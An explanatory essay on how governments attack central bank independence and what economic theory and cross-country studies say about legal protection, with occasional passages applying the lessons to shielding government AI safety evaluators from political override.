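# Central bank independence under political attack, and what it shows about protecting AI safety evaluators by law

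## What central bank independence is and how governments attack it

A central bank is the public institution that manages a country's money supply and, through it, the terms on which everyone else can borrow. The United States has the Federal Reserve (the Fed), euro countries share the European Central Bank (ECB), and most other states have their own. IMFS (2026), a Frankfurt institute for monetary research, defines central bank independence as the absence of political influence on monetary policy. Few central banks meet that definition all the time if it is taken literally.

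Legal independence is what the statute grants. Actual independence is the degree to which officials decide against the government's wishes, stay in office and see the decision stand. The two can move in opposite directions. After 2016, by a count that IMFS cites, legal reforms made central banks more independent in 35 cases and less so in only 7. Yet in *When It Matters Most*, ECB president Lagarde (2026) told fellow governors that actual independence had deteriorated over the past decade in almost half of the central banks in countries that produce 75% of world GDP. Her figure is based on a 2020 ECB paper, so the decade it describes is roughly the 2010s.

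### Interest rates, jobs and prices

A central bank's main tool is its policy interest rate. In the United States this is the federal funds rate, which banks pay to borrow reserves from one another overnight. Reserves are the balances that banks keep at the Federal Reserve (the Fed) to settle payments. The Fed steers the rate by paying interest on those reserves. As the Fed's *Monetary Policy* explains, a bank is unlikely to lend at less than it can earn by leaving its money at the Fed, so when the Fed pays more, borrowing costs rise across the economy.

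Rates on short-term business loans and floating-rate mortgages quickly follow the central bank's policy rate. A household that owes $300,000 at a floating rate pays about $3,000 less interest a year when the rate drops from 6% to 5%. Rates on longer loans depend on what lenders expect the policy rate to be over the life of the loan, so a central banker's remarks about next year can move mortgage rates today. Lower rates also tend to raise share and house prices and to weaken the currency, which makes the country's exports cheaper abroad. People and firms spend more, and firms hire to meet the demand.

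While many workers and factories are idle, the extra spending is mostly a gain. Once few are idle, it mostly pushes up prices, which is inflation. Raising the rate has the opposite effects. Borrowing becomes more expensive, spending slows, inflation falls, and some people lose their jobs in the process. The Fed's rate-setting committee aims for inflation of 2% a year.

The standard example of the painful version is Paul Volcker, who became Fed chair in 1979, when inflation was high. The news agency AP recounts that he pushed the policy rate to nearly 20%, that a sharp recession followed with unemployment of nearly 11%, and that by the mid-1980s inflation was back in the low single digits. (In June 2026 the rate stood at 3.6%.)

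### Why an elected government may want lower rates

Governments want low interest rates largely because cheaper loans and new jobs come first and inflation comes later, possibly after the next election. President Richard Nixon feared that high rates would cost him the 1972 election, and he pressed the Fed chair, Arthur Burns, to keep them low. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. As Schnabel (2026) summarizes it in *The quiet erosion of central bank independence*, even well-meaning policymakers are tempted by the short-term gain, and the economy ends up with higher inflation and no lasting gain in output. The short-term gain does seem to be real. Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, find that after governments change the central bank governor for political reasons, interest rates fall, inflation rises,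 and growth picks up for a while.

The other motive is to reduce interest costs on the government's own debt. Schnabel, who sits on the ECB's executive board, cites IMF figures that put US government debt at 124% of GDP in 2025 and project 142% for 2031. At the 2025 level, cutting the average interest rate by one percentage point would eventually save the government about 1.2% of GDP a year. Schnabel also points out that many governments have shifted towards shorter-term borrowing, so a rate rise now raises their interest costs sooner. But a lower policy rate may save less than the government hopes, because investors who expect a politically controlled bank to tolerate inflation may demand higher yields on long-term bonds.

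A government can have good reasons for such a demand. Central bankers make mistakes, and rates that are too high put people out of work. The cause of the 1970s inflation is also disputed. AP reports that economists widely blame Burns for letting inflation accelerate, while Lagarde attributes it to oil shocks that central banks didn't know how to interpret, and explicitly not to a lack of independence. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Fed has discretion over how to interpret its goals and faces no formal repercussions when it misses them. Eijffinger and de Haan (2026), in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability*, think that accountability should include some power to sanction a central bank that fails to meet its objectives. This is a good argument, but a government that wants lower rates for bad reasons can also use it.

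### The components of statutory insulation

Statutory insulation is the protection that a law gives officials against dismissal, instruction or loss of funds by the executive. It consists of several separate rules, each aimed at a different kind of interference. Adrian, Khan and Menand (2024), in *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence*, reduce the legal side to ten yes-or-no questions, which they weight by the answers of 87 central banks to a survey. The components that matter most here are these:

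- Appointment. Adrian and colleagues count a governor as independent only if somebody outside the executive, such as the legislature, has a part in the choice. This is meant to stop a government from simply installing a loyalist.
- Length of term. A term longer than the electoral cycle stops a government from controlling officials through the prospect of reappointment. Fed governors serve 14 years, and the Federal Reserve explains that a governor who has served a full term cannot have another.
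- Staggering. One Fed governor's term ends on 31 January of every even-numbered year, so a president gets two scheduled vacancies on a board of seven in four years. That stops one election from turning over the majority, provided nobody leaves early.
- Grounds for removal. Under the Federal Reserve Act, whose text the Federal Reserve publishes, a president can remove a governor only "for cause". For-cause removal means that dismissal needs a legally sufficient reason, and its purpose is to stop dismissals over policy.
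- Procedure for removal. Notice and a chance to reply stop a government from ending a career by announcement before anyone has examined the charge. In June 2026 the Supreme Court required both in the case of Lisa Cook, a Fed governor whom President Trump has tried to dismiss.
- Freedom from instruction. Article 130 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* forbids the ECB and the national central banks to seek or take instructions, and governments undertake in the same article not to try to influence them. This stops a minister from ordering a rate cut.
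- An own budget. The Fed does not depend on annual appropriations from Congress, which stops politicians from starving it into agreement.
- A ban on lending to the government. Article 123 of the same treaty, in the text that EUR-Lex (2016) publishes, prohibits overdrafts for public authorities and direct purchases of their debt. It stops a treasury from paying its bills with newly created money.
- Decision by committee. Twelve people vote on US interest rates: the seven governors, the president of the New York Reserve Bank, and four of the other eleven regional Reserve Bank presidents in rotation. This stops a government from getting its way by capturing one person.

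These rules depend on one another. Adrian and colleagues give no partial credit for a long term without protection from removal, because a fourteen-year term gives little security to someone the president can dismiss at any time. They criticise the older index that most researchers use, published by Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti in 1992, for giving such credit. That index gives a bank 0.15 of the 0.20 points available for the chief executive's position if its own board appoints the governor for ten years and the governor may hold no other office, even if the government can dismiss the governor at any time for no reason.

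A gap in one rule can also undo another. Section 11(f) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Board fire Reserve Bank presidents (Wilcox 2026, *Do Federal Reserve Bank Presidents Have For Cause Protection*). Five of them vote on the Federal Open Market Committee alongside the seven Board members. A US president who secured four Board seats might therefore gain power over those five voters too, and the committee's size would then protect its independence much less than it appears to.

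The wording of the bank's goals also matters, although it doesn't protect officials from being fired. Adrian and colleagues ask whether price stability clearly ranks above all other goals. The Fed's mandate includes both maximum employment and stable prices without ranking them, so a president who demands lower rates to support employment can cite the statute.

### The methods of attack

The easiest method is for a president or minister to say publicly that interest rates are too high and let officials, markets and voters draw their own conclusions. In *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, Binder (2021) reviewed country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 and found that about 10% faced political pressure in an average year, nearly always for looser policy. Banks with high legal independence also faced it often. Binder wrote in a blog summary of the work that 39% of the banks had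 faced pressure at least once. Both figures include only pressure that was noticed and reported.

Dismissal is the most visible method, and Turkey's president has used it on a series of central bank governors since 2019. A government can get much the same result by waiting for a governor's term to end and not extending it. For two decades, governors of India's central bank had received a two-year extension after their first three years, but Raghuram Rajan left without one in 2016, after weeks of public attacks. Laws that allow dismissal only for cause don't prevent this, because the governor isn't dismissed.

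Where the law forbids dismissing officials over policy, a government that wants one gone needs another reason, and an investigation can supply it. The two sides usually dispute whether the charge is a pretext, meaning a stated reason that hides the real one. The Trump administration alleges that Cook committed mortgage fraud before she joined the Fed, which she denies. Her lawyers call the panel examining the matter a façade, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

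Pretexts also make political attacks harder for researchers to count. Bolhuis and colleagues sorted 132 changes of governor into political and non-political ones. In doubtful cases, the three economists each read the press coverage separately, and they classed a departure as non-political if all three agreed that a personal scandal had caused it. That seems right for the head of the Swiss National Bank, who resigned in 2012 over his wife's currency purchase. But a political removal would also be classed as non-political if its pretext convinced all three, so this kind of count will tend to miss the best-disguised attacks.

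Packing the board means filling its seats with people who already agree with the government. This requires vacancies, which a government can create by using the previous methods to force members out. Packing can also be entirely lawful, because a president may appoint allies to seats that fall vacant on schedule, and those allies may vote for the interest rate cuts they always favoured.

A government with a legislative majority can amend the law to shorten terms, add seats, rewrite the mandate or give a minister the final say. SUERF's *Populism and central bank independence*, a note from a European forum for research on money and finance, links rising populism within a country to weaker legal independence but finds no matching rise in dismissals of governors. Changes to the law can also look like good governance, as a reporting duty would to most people. In the late 1970s the US Congress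 imposed extensive reporting requirements on the Fed. Adrian and colleagues, citing earlier work by Menand, describe these requirements as a way to reduce the Fed's independence from the legislature.

A government can put pressure on a central bank by cutting its funds if the legislature must approve the bank's budget each year. It can also withhold money from a bank that has made losses and needs new capital from the treasury, which is why Adrian and colleagues ask whether a bank has its own capital and a reserve fund.

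The last method is private pressure, such as a telephone call or a hint about reappointment, which may leave no record. The official can present the resulting decision as an ordinary judgment about the economy, and may half believe it. Even without such pressure, officials may do what the government wants because they fear one of the other methods, such as an order or dismissal. This is called anticipatory compliance.

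### Three outcomes

The law can protect a central bank in three different ways. It can keep an official in the post, preserve the bank's legal powers, and let officials make the decisions they would have made without political pressure.

Under Volcker all three held. Under Burns, on the usual account, only the first two did: he stayed in office and the Fed kept its legal power to set interest rates, but it set them lower than it should have. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* treats this combination as a normal result of bargaining. It models a game between a government, a central bank and the financial markets, and predicts that a populist government willing to accept the consequences of an open fight will often win concessions without changing the bank's legal status. Its data on political pressure are consistent with this. A government may also dismiss a governor and still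 fail to get its rate cut, if the rest of the committee outvotes the replacement.

The third outcome matters most for the economy and is the hardest to observe. Anyone can check whether a governor is still in office or whether parliament has amended the statute, but to tell whether pressure changed a decision, we need to know what the committee would have done without it. A committee that cuts rates after a president demands it may have made the same cut anyway, based on the data. A refusal to cut doesn't show that pressure had no effect, since officials under attack might hold rates too high for a time to show that they haven't given in.

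The same three outcomes can also occur separately for an AI safety evaluator, a body that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour and reports what it finds. Suppose a government evaluator makes a threshold finding, meaning that a model has reached a level of danger at which its release or training is supposed to stop. Suppose also that the model belongs to a national champion, a domestic company the government favours for economic or strategic reasons. If the executive orders the evaluator to clear the model, would a law like those that protect central bankers protect the finding, or only the jobs of the officials who made it?

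## Why a law might or might not bind a government: the theory

A government that wants lower interest rates may be able to change or ignore the law that protects its central bankers. Economists have argued for decades about how much such a law can achieve. They usually start from time inconsistency, which can tempt even a well-meaning government into causing inflation.

### Time inconsistency

A policy is time-inconsistent if a government has good reason to announce it but, once people have acted on the announcement, good reason to drop it. Kydland and Prescott (1977) give the example of a flood plain in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. It would be best if nobody built houses there, so the government might announce that it will never pay for dams and levees. But if people build anyway, the best policy is then to protect the houses. People know this, so they build, and the army's engineers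 then build the levees. A law against building houses there would have prevented this. Kydland and Prescott won the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics partly for this argument.

Inflation works in a similar way if firms and workers agree on wages before they know how fast prices will rise. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour becomes cheap relative to what firms can charge, firms hire, and unemployment falls:

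u = 5 − (π − πᵉ)

Here u is unemployment in percent, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected, both in percentage points above the target. The 5% is the natural rate, meaning the unemployment that remains when inflation surprises nobody. Suppose the government would like unemployment of 3% and inflation on target, and suffers this loss when it misses them:

L = π² + (u − 3)²

The numbers are invented. The loss function is a simple case of the one in Barro and Gordon's *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (1981; final version published 1983).

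| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People believe a promise of zero and the government keeps it | 0 | 0 | 5% | 4 |
| People believe the promise and the government breaks it | 0 | 1 | 4% | 2 |
| People expect the government to do whatever suits it, and it does | 2 | 2 | 5% | 8 |
| People expect 2, but the government holds inflation at zero | 2 | 0 | 7% | 16 |

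Once expectations are fixed, the government's loss is smallest at π = (2 + πᵉ)/2. If people expect zero inflation, the government chooses 1%. If they learn from this and expect 1%, it chooses 1.5%, and so on up to 2%, where it no longer gains from a surprise. Unemployment is then back at 5%, but inflation is 2 points higher. Barro and Gordon write that surprises can't happen systematically once people understand the policymaker's objectives.

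Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness isn't the cause. The government in the third row makes the best choice available to it, since lower inflation would cause a recession (the fourth row), but it would be better off if it had been unable to choose.

Some economists doubt that central bankers behave like this. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, has argued that they don't try to push unemployment below its natural rate. If he is right, the bias disappears. I don't think this matters much for political attacks on central banks, because it is enough for the elected government to be tempted to push unemployment that low.

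### Delegating to someone stricter

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain by handing monetary policy to a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. Suppose the banker gives inflation four times as much weight in the loss function as the government does. Because people know this, expected and actual inflation both settle at 0.5% instead of 2%, while unemployment stays at 5%. By the government's own measure, the loss falls from 8 to 4.25, which is nearly as good as the result of a promise that everyone believes.

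A strict central banker does less to offset a shock than society would want. Suppose an oil shock adds 5 points to unemployment. A policymaker with society's preferences would accept 2.5 points more inflation to halve that rise. The strict banker accepts only 1 point, which leaves unemployment 4 points higher. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, and so still cares about unemployment.

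### The problem moves

Rogoff's remedy works only if the government leaves the banker alone, and the government has a reason not to. If people expect inflation of 0.5, the government could set aside the bank's decision (an override) and choose inflation of 1.25, which would lower unemployment to 4.25%. Its loss would fall from 4.25 to about 3.1. If an override carries no penalty, the government will do this every time. People will expect it to, and inflation will return to 2, its level without an independent bank.

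Bennett McCallum raised this objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). He argued that if governments have no way to bind themselves, the problem applies to the government and the central bank together, and a contract between them merely relocates it. Bilbiie formally proved a stronger version of the argument in *Deus ex machina* (2006). McCallum had argued that the government wouldn't enforce the ideal contract, whereas in Bilbiie's model it wouldn't even write one, because the terms it prefers lead back to the high-inflation outcome. Making the contract harder to revise only postpones the problem unless the government is infinitely averse to changing it.

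In *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?*, McCallum (1996) argued that inflation need not be high. Thoughtful central bankers would like lower unemployment, but they can see that exploiting people's expectations fails on average, so they refrain. He compared the Fed's actual policy rate with the rate prescribed by the Taylor rule, a formula that raises the rate when inflation or output is too high. From the start of 1974 until late 1980, the actual rate was always at least 3 percentage points below the prescribed rate. The Fed's governors had for-cause protection throughout those years, as they did later when policy was much tighter. This suggests that what central bankers believe can matter more than the statute. But governments choose central bankers, and a government that wants inflationary policy can look for people who believe in it.

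Fear of losing credibility may also restrain a government. In a companion paper, Barro and Gordon found that a policymaker may give up the short-term benefit of surprise inflation to keep inflation low later. The result was better than under unrestricted discretion but worse than under the ideal rule. A government that expects to leave office soon has less reason to protect its credibility, so this restraint is probably weakest when a close election makes lower rates most attractive.

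### Independence needs defenders

Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that central bank independence has winners and losers. The studies he cites found that bringing inflation down causes at least as much unemployment in countries with independent central banks as elsewhere. Those who lose their jobs have a reason to oppose the bank, and a statute doesn't remove that reason. The bank therefore needs a group that will defend it while it brings inflation down. Posen thought the financial sector was the only group well placed to do this, since inflation hurts banks' share prices and officials rely on bankers for information and advice.

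He built an index of how effectively a country's financial sector could oppose inflation. A country scored higher if its banks could combine several kinds of financial business, if somebody other than the central bank supervised them, and if it was a federal state. It scored lower if its legislature was split among many parties. Across 17 rich countries from 1950 to 1989, a one-standard-deviation rise in the index was associated with about 1.3 percentage points less inflation. Once he controlled for the index, legal independence had no significant effect on inflation.

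This evidence is weaker than it looks. Posen measured conditions that should make lobbying easier, but did not observe any bankers defending a central bank. Federalism might lower inflation for other reasons, for example because federal states give more people the power to block a decision. But his more general claim seems right to me, that a protection that hurts some voters needs other people who will give something up to keep it. The financial sector can't always fill that role, because, as Posen points out, banks adapt to very high inflation when it lasts a long time and may come to support it.

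### An override that costs something

Susanne Lohmann gave the most direct reply to McCallum's objection in 1992, before he made it. In her model the government can override a strict central banker, but incurs a penalty for doing so. In the example above, suppose the penalty is 5, in the same units as the loss. In a normal year an override gains the government only about 1.1, so it leaves the banker alone and the country keeps most of the benefit of low inflation. After the oil shock an override would gain it about 10.1, which is more than the penalty, so the government has reason to override the banker.

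The banker can see this too. To stay in charge, the banker lets inflation rise to about 2.2% instead of 1.5%, which brings unemployment down from 9% to about 8.3%. That is just enough that an override would no longer leave the government better off. The government never has to use its power, so to an outsider the central bank appears to make its own decisions. I assume here that such shocks are rare enough not to change the inflation people expect.

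In Lohmann's model this is good, because the banker gives way only in emergencies, when a strict policy would do the most harm. But it is hard to tell apart from anticipatory compliance. If the government's gain from an override is high because of an approaching election instead of an oil shock, the banker will still give way to avoid one.

Lohmann and Bilbiie disagree about how far a penalty of this kind can bind a government, and I think the answer depends largely on who controls the penalty. If the government sets it, for instance in a law that its own majority can repeal, the government can reduce it whenever it wants an override. The penalty is more dependable if it comes from people the government doesn't control.

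### Veto players

A veto player is a person or body, such as a court or a senate, whose consent is needed to change a policy or law. Keefer and Stasavage (1998) argued in *When does delegation improve credibility?* that checks and balances make delegation credible because no single actor can override a legally independent central bank. Their tests on rich and developing countries supported this. They also expected the gain in credibility to be greatest where political polarization is high.

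Requiring more institutions to agree before a central bank can be overridden adds protection only if the people in them want different things. Suppose three bodies must all agree, and each favours overriding the bank half the time. If they decide independently, all three agree to override it in one case out of eight. If the same party controls all three and they always think alike, they agree to override it in one case out of two, the same as a single body would.

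It also matters who acts first. *The limits of delegation* (2003), a later article by the same two political economists, found that the effect of veto players depends partly on how they divide control over the agenda and on whether they have delegated decisions to an independent agency. A government that wants to repeal a central bank law needs the legislature to act, so a deadlocked legislature protects the bank. A president who can dismiss a governor by announcement needs nobody else to act. The governor stays out unless somebody reinstates her, so the same deadlock helps the president.

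Delay works against the president, however, if a court issues an interim injunction, an order that keeps things as they are while it decides the case. Here, that means the governor stays in office. The injunction may matter as much as the final judgment, especially for officials with only a year or two left in their terms.

### The override inequality

The different theories fit into one condition. A government will override the bank when

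gain > legal cost + legislative cost + market cost + electoral cost

The gain and the costs are all what the government expects, since it has to decide before it knows the outcome. The gain is the value of getting its way, multiplied by the chance that the override changes the decision. The legal cost is the chance that a court reverses the override, multiplied by what the government would lose if that happened. The legislative cost includes blocked nominees and lost votes on other bills. The market costs are mainly higher yields on government debt and a weaker currency. The electoral cost is the support the government loses because voters dislike the override or the inflation that follows.

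Here is the calculation for one government under two sets of courts. The numbers are invented and measure political value in arbitrary points. If the government loses in court, it forfeits the whole gain of 10 and loses a further 5 through embarrassment.

| | Strong courts | Weak courts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from the override | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that a court reverses it | 80% | 10% |
| Loss if a court reverses it | 15 | 15 |
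| Expected legal cost | 12 | 1.5 |
| Expected legislative cost | 1 | 1 |
| Expected market cost | 3 | 3 |
| Expected electoral cost | 1 | 1 |
| Total expected cost | 17 | 6.5 |
| Does the government override? | No | Yes |

With these numbers, the government overrides whenever it thinks its chance of losing in court is below one in three. The statute's wording could be identical in both columns.

The speed of the courts matters as well. Suppose the strong courts are still 80% likely to rule against the government, but take so long that it has enjoyed 9 of its 10 points before they rule. Defeat would then mean losing only the last point, plus the 5 points of embarrassment. The expected legal cost drops from 12 to 4.8 and the total to 9.8, which is less than the 10 points the government stands to gain, so it goes ahead even though it will probably lose in court. An interim injunction would restore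 the original result, because the government would gain nothing while it waited for the ruling.

Markets can make up for weak courts. In the right-hand column, an expected market cost of more than 6.5 would stop the override. But the market cost depends partly on how much investors trust the courts. Investors who expect the courts to reinstate a governor may barely react to her dismissal, so a calm bond market can mean either that investors don't think independence matters or that they think it is safe. And a leader who sincerely believes that lower interest rates reduce inflation won't expect much of a market cost.

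A law can protect an independent body by raising the legal obstacles to political interference or by reducing what the government gains from it. Allowing members to be removed only for cause raises the legal obstacles. Staggered terms and committees reduce the gain, because replacing one member may not change the vote.

A government also loses something by applying pressure privately, but much less than by dismissing a governor openly. If a telephone call to the governor would gain the government 3 points and lose it 0.5, the call is worth making under either set of courts. Better legal protection against dismissal doesn't change this, and may make such calls more common, because a government deterred from open dismissal will look for a method that loses it less.

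### When the government should win

Treating every override as a failure, as I have so far, is unfair to elected governments. Central bankers are unelected, yet their decisions put some people out of work. *Reflections on the Current Fashion for Central Bank Independence* argues that the time-inconsistency literature ignores the danger of giving central bankers too much discretion. Palley (2019), in *Central Bank Independence*, goes further and describes independence as a way to build neoliberal interests into the institutions of the state. Even readers who reject Palley's view have reason for concern, because on Posen's account independence is strongest where bankers lobby for it most effectively.

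In his book *Unelected Power*, Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposes conditions under which such delegation is legitimate. Roughly, elected legislators should set a clear goal that they can monitor, the public should broadly agree on that goal, and the problem should be the difficulty of sticking to it. Elected politicians should keep the big choices about who gains and who loses. By this standard, a central bank with a mandate for price stability may refuse to cut rates before an election, but it may not choose its own mandate.

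Some overrides are therefore legitimate. A legislature that openly changes the bank's goal for the future is doing its job, even if economists think the new goal is a mistake. Some countries' laws let a minister overrule the bank in a published order, so voters can judge the minister for it. Dismissing a governor under a pretext is different, because the government hides its policy reason from voters, who then can't judge it.

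Lohmann's model leads to a similar conclusion on purely economic grounds. If the government could not override the banker, the country would be stuck with 9% unemployment after the oil shock. So an override should be very difficult but possible, and a bank that has never lost a conflict with its government isn't necessarily well designed. Judging its design also requires knowing what the conflicts were about and whether the government fought them in the open.

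### What the theories predict

If McCallum's objection is a complete explanation, legal wording should make little difference once a president is determined to get lower rates, and Turkish and American central bankers should do about equally badly under equal pressure. Keefer and Stasavage's account instead implies that governors should lose their jobs easily where one person can dismiss them and no court or legislature will intervene, and keep them where judges or senators disagree with the president and can act in time. It also implies that American central bankers would quickly lose protection if the president's allies came to control all the bodies that could object.

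By Posen's theory, a central bank should hold out longer where bankers and investors speak up for it, whatever the statute says. Turkey doesn't look promising on this account, because its inflation averaged more than 30% a year in the 1980s, so high that Posen left that decade out of his sample, and its banks had long been used to operating with inflation.

Lohmann's model predicts few dismissals anywhere, because a central banker who knows what the government will tolerate gives way before being dismissed. The model therefore does not easily explain a series of dismissals. Either the governors misjudged what the president would tolerate, or they preferred losing the job to giving way. Under the model, rare dismissals do not show that a central bank's decisions were independent, since those decisions may have moved towards the government's wishes in any severe downturn.

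The theory of time inconsistency implies that dismissing a central banker for political reasons will raise expected inflation, and with it long-term interest rates. This gives central bankers protection that officials who publish unwelcome figures may lack. If a government dismisses its chief statistician, investors may trust the next figures less, but the effect on the interest rate on its debt is less direct. The link is weaker still for an AI safety evaluator whose finding would stop the release of a national champion's model. Investors in that company might even welcome the government overriding the evaluator. Since the market reaction would do little to deter the government, and might encourage it, nearly all the deterrence would have to come from courts, legislators and voters.

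## Cross-country studies of legal independence and actual behaviour

Economists have tried to find out whether a law can restrain a government that wants lower interest rates by comparing countries. They score each central bank law for legal independence and then check whether banks with high scores behave differently from banks with low ones. Nobody can observe actual independence directly, so most researchers look at inflation or at how long governors stay in office.

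### Scoring a law

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, built the index that Adrian and colleagues criticise. They read the central bank laws of up to 72 countries for four periods between 1950 and 1989 and answered sixteen questions about each law, using only the written text. They scored each answer from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent).

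| Group of questions | What they cover | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governor (4 questions) | Length of term, who appoints, grounds for dismissal, whether the governor may hold other offices | 0.20 |
| Policy (3) | Who sets monetary policy, who has the last word in a conflict, whether the bank has a role in the government's budget | 0.15 |
| Objectives (1) | How much priority price stability has | 0.15 |
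| Lending to the government (8) | Limits on the amount, the terms and the borrowers | 0.50 |

The index's weights are based on judgement, though equal weights gave a very similar index. Half of the score is about lending, and the question about dismissal counts for only 5%.

The Fed's scores for the 1980s, for example, were 0.25 for the four-year term, 0.50 for the method of appointment, and 1 for the rule against holding other offices. It scored 0 for dismissal, the value assigned when the executive can dismiss the governor unconditionally. The four scores average 0.44, which, with a weight of 0.20, contributes 0.09 to the Fed's total of 0.48.

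The 0 looks like a mistake, since a president can remove a Fed governor only for cause. The four-year term suggests an explanation: the coders apparently scored the post of Fed chair, and the Federal Reserve Act has no for-cause rule for the chairmanship itself. If they had scored the protection that all seven governors have, the answer would have been 0.83 and the total about 0.52. Argentina and Turkey both got 0.83 for dismissal, so on this question they came out well ahead of the United States. (A law with no dismissal clause at all gets the full 1, although a government might treat the gap as permission.)

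Scoring a law also takes judgement, so the index is less precise than its decimal scores make it look. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) cites Gabriel Mangano's comparison of this index with another well-known one. The two indices shared nine criteria and seventeen countries, and Mangano found real problems of interpretation in almost a third of the values. For nearly 60% of the countries, the indices differed on whether the central bank could legally buy newly issued government debt.

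Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* improved coverage by scoring laws in 154 countries for each year from 1972 to 2017, so researchers can now see when each law changed. Adrian and colleagues aimed for simplicity, using ten yes-or-no questions. Both of these newer indices still measure legal independence, not whether governments obey the law.

### Governor turnover

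Governor turnover is the average number of changes of central bank governor per year, so a rate of 0.2 means a new governor every five years on average. Cukierman and colleagues treated high turnover as a sign of low actual independence. A government that often appoints a new governor can keep choosing people who will do what it wants, and some departures may be dismissals of governors who refused.

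Argentina shows why researchers wanted a measure of independence that doesn't depend on the law. Its central bank governors had a legal term of four years, but by tradition they offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. Between 1950 and 1989 they stayed in office for about thirteen months on average.

Cukierman and colleagues thought independence was likely to decline seriously once turnover rose above a threshold between 0.2 and 0.25. Most electoral cycles last at least four years, so above that rate the typical governor leaves sooner than the politicians do and has little reason to start a policy that will work only after they have left. They reached this range by argument rather than by estimating it, but the data fit it reasonably well. When they split the sample at 0.25, turnover was clearly related to inflation above that rate and only marginally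 related below it.

| Country, 1980s | Legal index | Governor turnover | Inflation (log %) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 0.69 | 0.10 | 3 |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Turkey | 0.46 | 0.40 | 41 |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.00 | 143 |
| United Kingdom | 0.27 | 0.10 | 7 |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.30 | 3 |

Log percentages understate very high rates. Argentina's 143 means that prices roughly quadrupled every year.

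Low turnover of governors is much less informative about a central bank's independence than high turnover, because a government has no reason to dismiss a governor who does as he is told. Britain changed governors no more often than Germany, even though British law gave the Bank of England no say in setting monetary policy and the German Bundesbank had the highest legal independence score of all. Across all countries, the rank correlation between legal independence and turnover was practically zero, and the legal length of a governor's term explained very little of how long governors actually stayed.

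Turnover also counts dismissals, retirements and deaths together. *When Is a Central Bank Governor Replaced?* (2010), by Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan, uses data on terms of office in 137 countries since 1970. Governors were more likely to be replaced the more of their term had passed, as one would expect if fixed terms affect when governors leave. Replacement was also more likely around elections, during political instability and when inflation was high. The link with inflation is a problem for anyone who uses turnover to explain inflation, because a governor may lose the job for letting prices rise rather than for refusing to let them rise.

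### What the two measures predict

Cukierman and colleagues compared both measures with inflation, using one observation for each country in each period. They expressed inflation as the fraction of value that money loses in a year, π/(1 + π), where π is the annual inflation rate, so that a few hyperinflations would not dominate the result.

In rich countries, greater legal independence predicted lower inflation, while turnover of central bank governors was not a useful predictor. Going from Norway's legal score of 0.17 to Germany's 0.69 was estimated to lower inflation from 8% to about 4.5%. In developing countries, the legal index had no relation to inflation, but raising turnover from one change every five years to two was estimated to raise inflation from 10% to about 17%. One suggested explanation is that rich countries have a stronger norm of obeying the law.

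When Cukierman and colleagues tested the parts of the index separately, the limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole result in rich countries. The clauses about the governor's appointment and dismissal, who sets policy, and the bank's objectives added nothing significant. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* draws a similar conclusion about this kind of study, and notes that the Fed can't lend directly to the government anyway. AI safety evaluators don't lend to the government either, so the main protections they could take from central bank law are those against dismissal and instruction, which had no measured effect.

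This doesn't prove that such protection is useless. The rich-country sample had only 79 observations, the laws rarely changed, and the protections tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. A dismissal rule might also protect a decision without measurably changing average inflation over a decade.

Cukierman and colleagues also tested whether it matters if a government breaks its own law. They divided the time governors served by the legal term. This ratio predicted inflation by itself, but not once they included turnover. So frequent changes of governor seem to do the harm whether or not they break the law, and a short legal term may be as bad as a long one that the government ignores, even if the short term is respected.

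### Who wins a conflict

The most relevant question for an official under pressure is who wins when the government and the central bank disagree. Cukierman and colleagues asked monetary policy specialists at central banks this question in a questionnaire about the 1980s, and could code the answers for 22 countries. Only two, Germany and Finland, had clear cases in which the bank won. The government had won every time in nine countries, including Australia, Belgium, Ireland and the United Kingdom. The other eleven fell in between.

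Finland's legal score was 0.28, well below the 0.44 of Ireland, where the government always won. The sample is small, and the respondents were judging their own institutions or ones they knew well. But their answers are closer to a measure of actual independence than inflation is. In a regression with all three measures, the overall questionnaire score and turnover both predicted inflation, while the legal index did not.

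Binder's data on political pressure, which she coded from country-risk analysts' reports, cover far more countries. They seem fairly good as a count of visible conflict, but they are a poorer guide to how often banks gave in, because the analysts usually can't see what a bank would have done without the pressure.

She found that legally independent banks also face frequent pressure, which has two possible explanations. Governments may not take the law seriously, or they may press in public because the law stops them from giving orders. In the second case, frequent pressure is a sign that the law works. A minister who sets the interest rate himself, as British chancellors did until 1997, doesn't need to campaign for a lower one. Counting instances of pressure can't show which explanation is right. A country with no recorded pressure may have either a secure central bank or an obedient one.

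### Where reform lowers inflation

Acemoglu and colleagues asked whether a central bank law works better in some political systems than in others. They tested whether inflation fell within a country after it strengthened its law, rather than comparing countries with one another. The study covered 52 countries from 1972 to 2005, and 40 of them had such a reform. They controlled for each country's usual level of inflation and for worldwide changes from year to year.

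They sorted the countries by how tightly institutions such as legislatures and courts constrain the executive, using a standard political science database that scores this from 1 to 7. Countries within one standard deviation of the average counted as medium. Eight countries had weak constraints, 25 had medium ones, and 19, mostly rich democracies, had strong ones.

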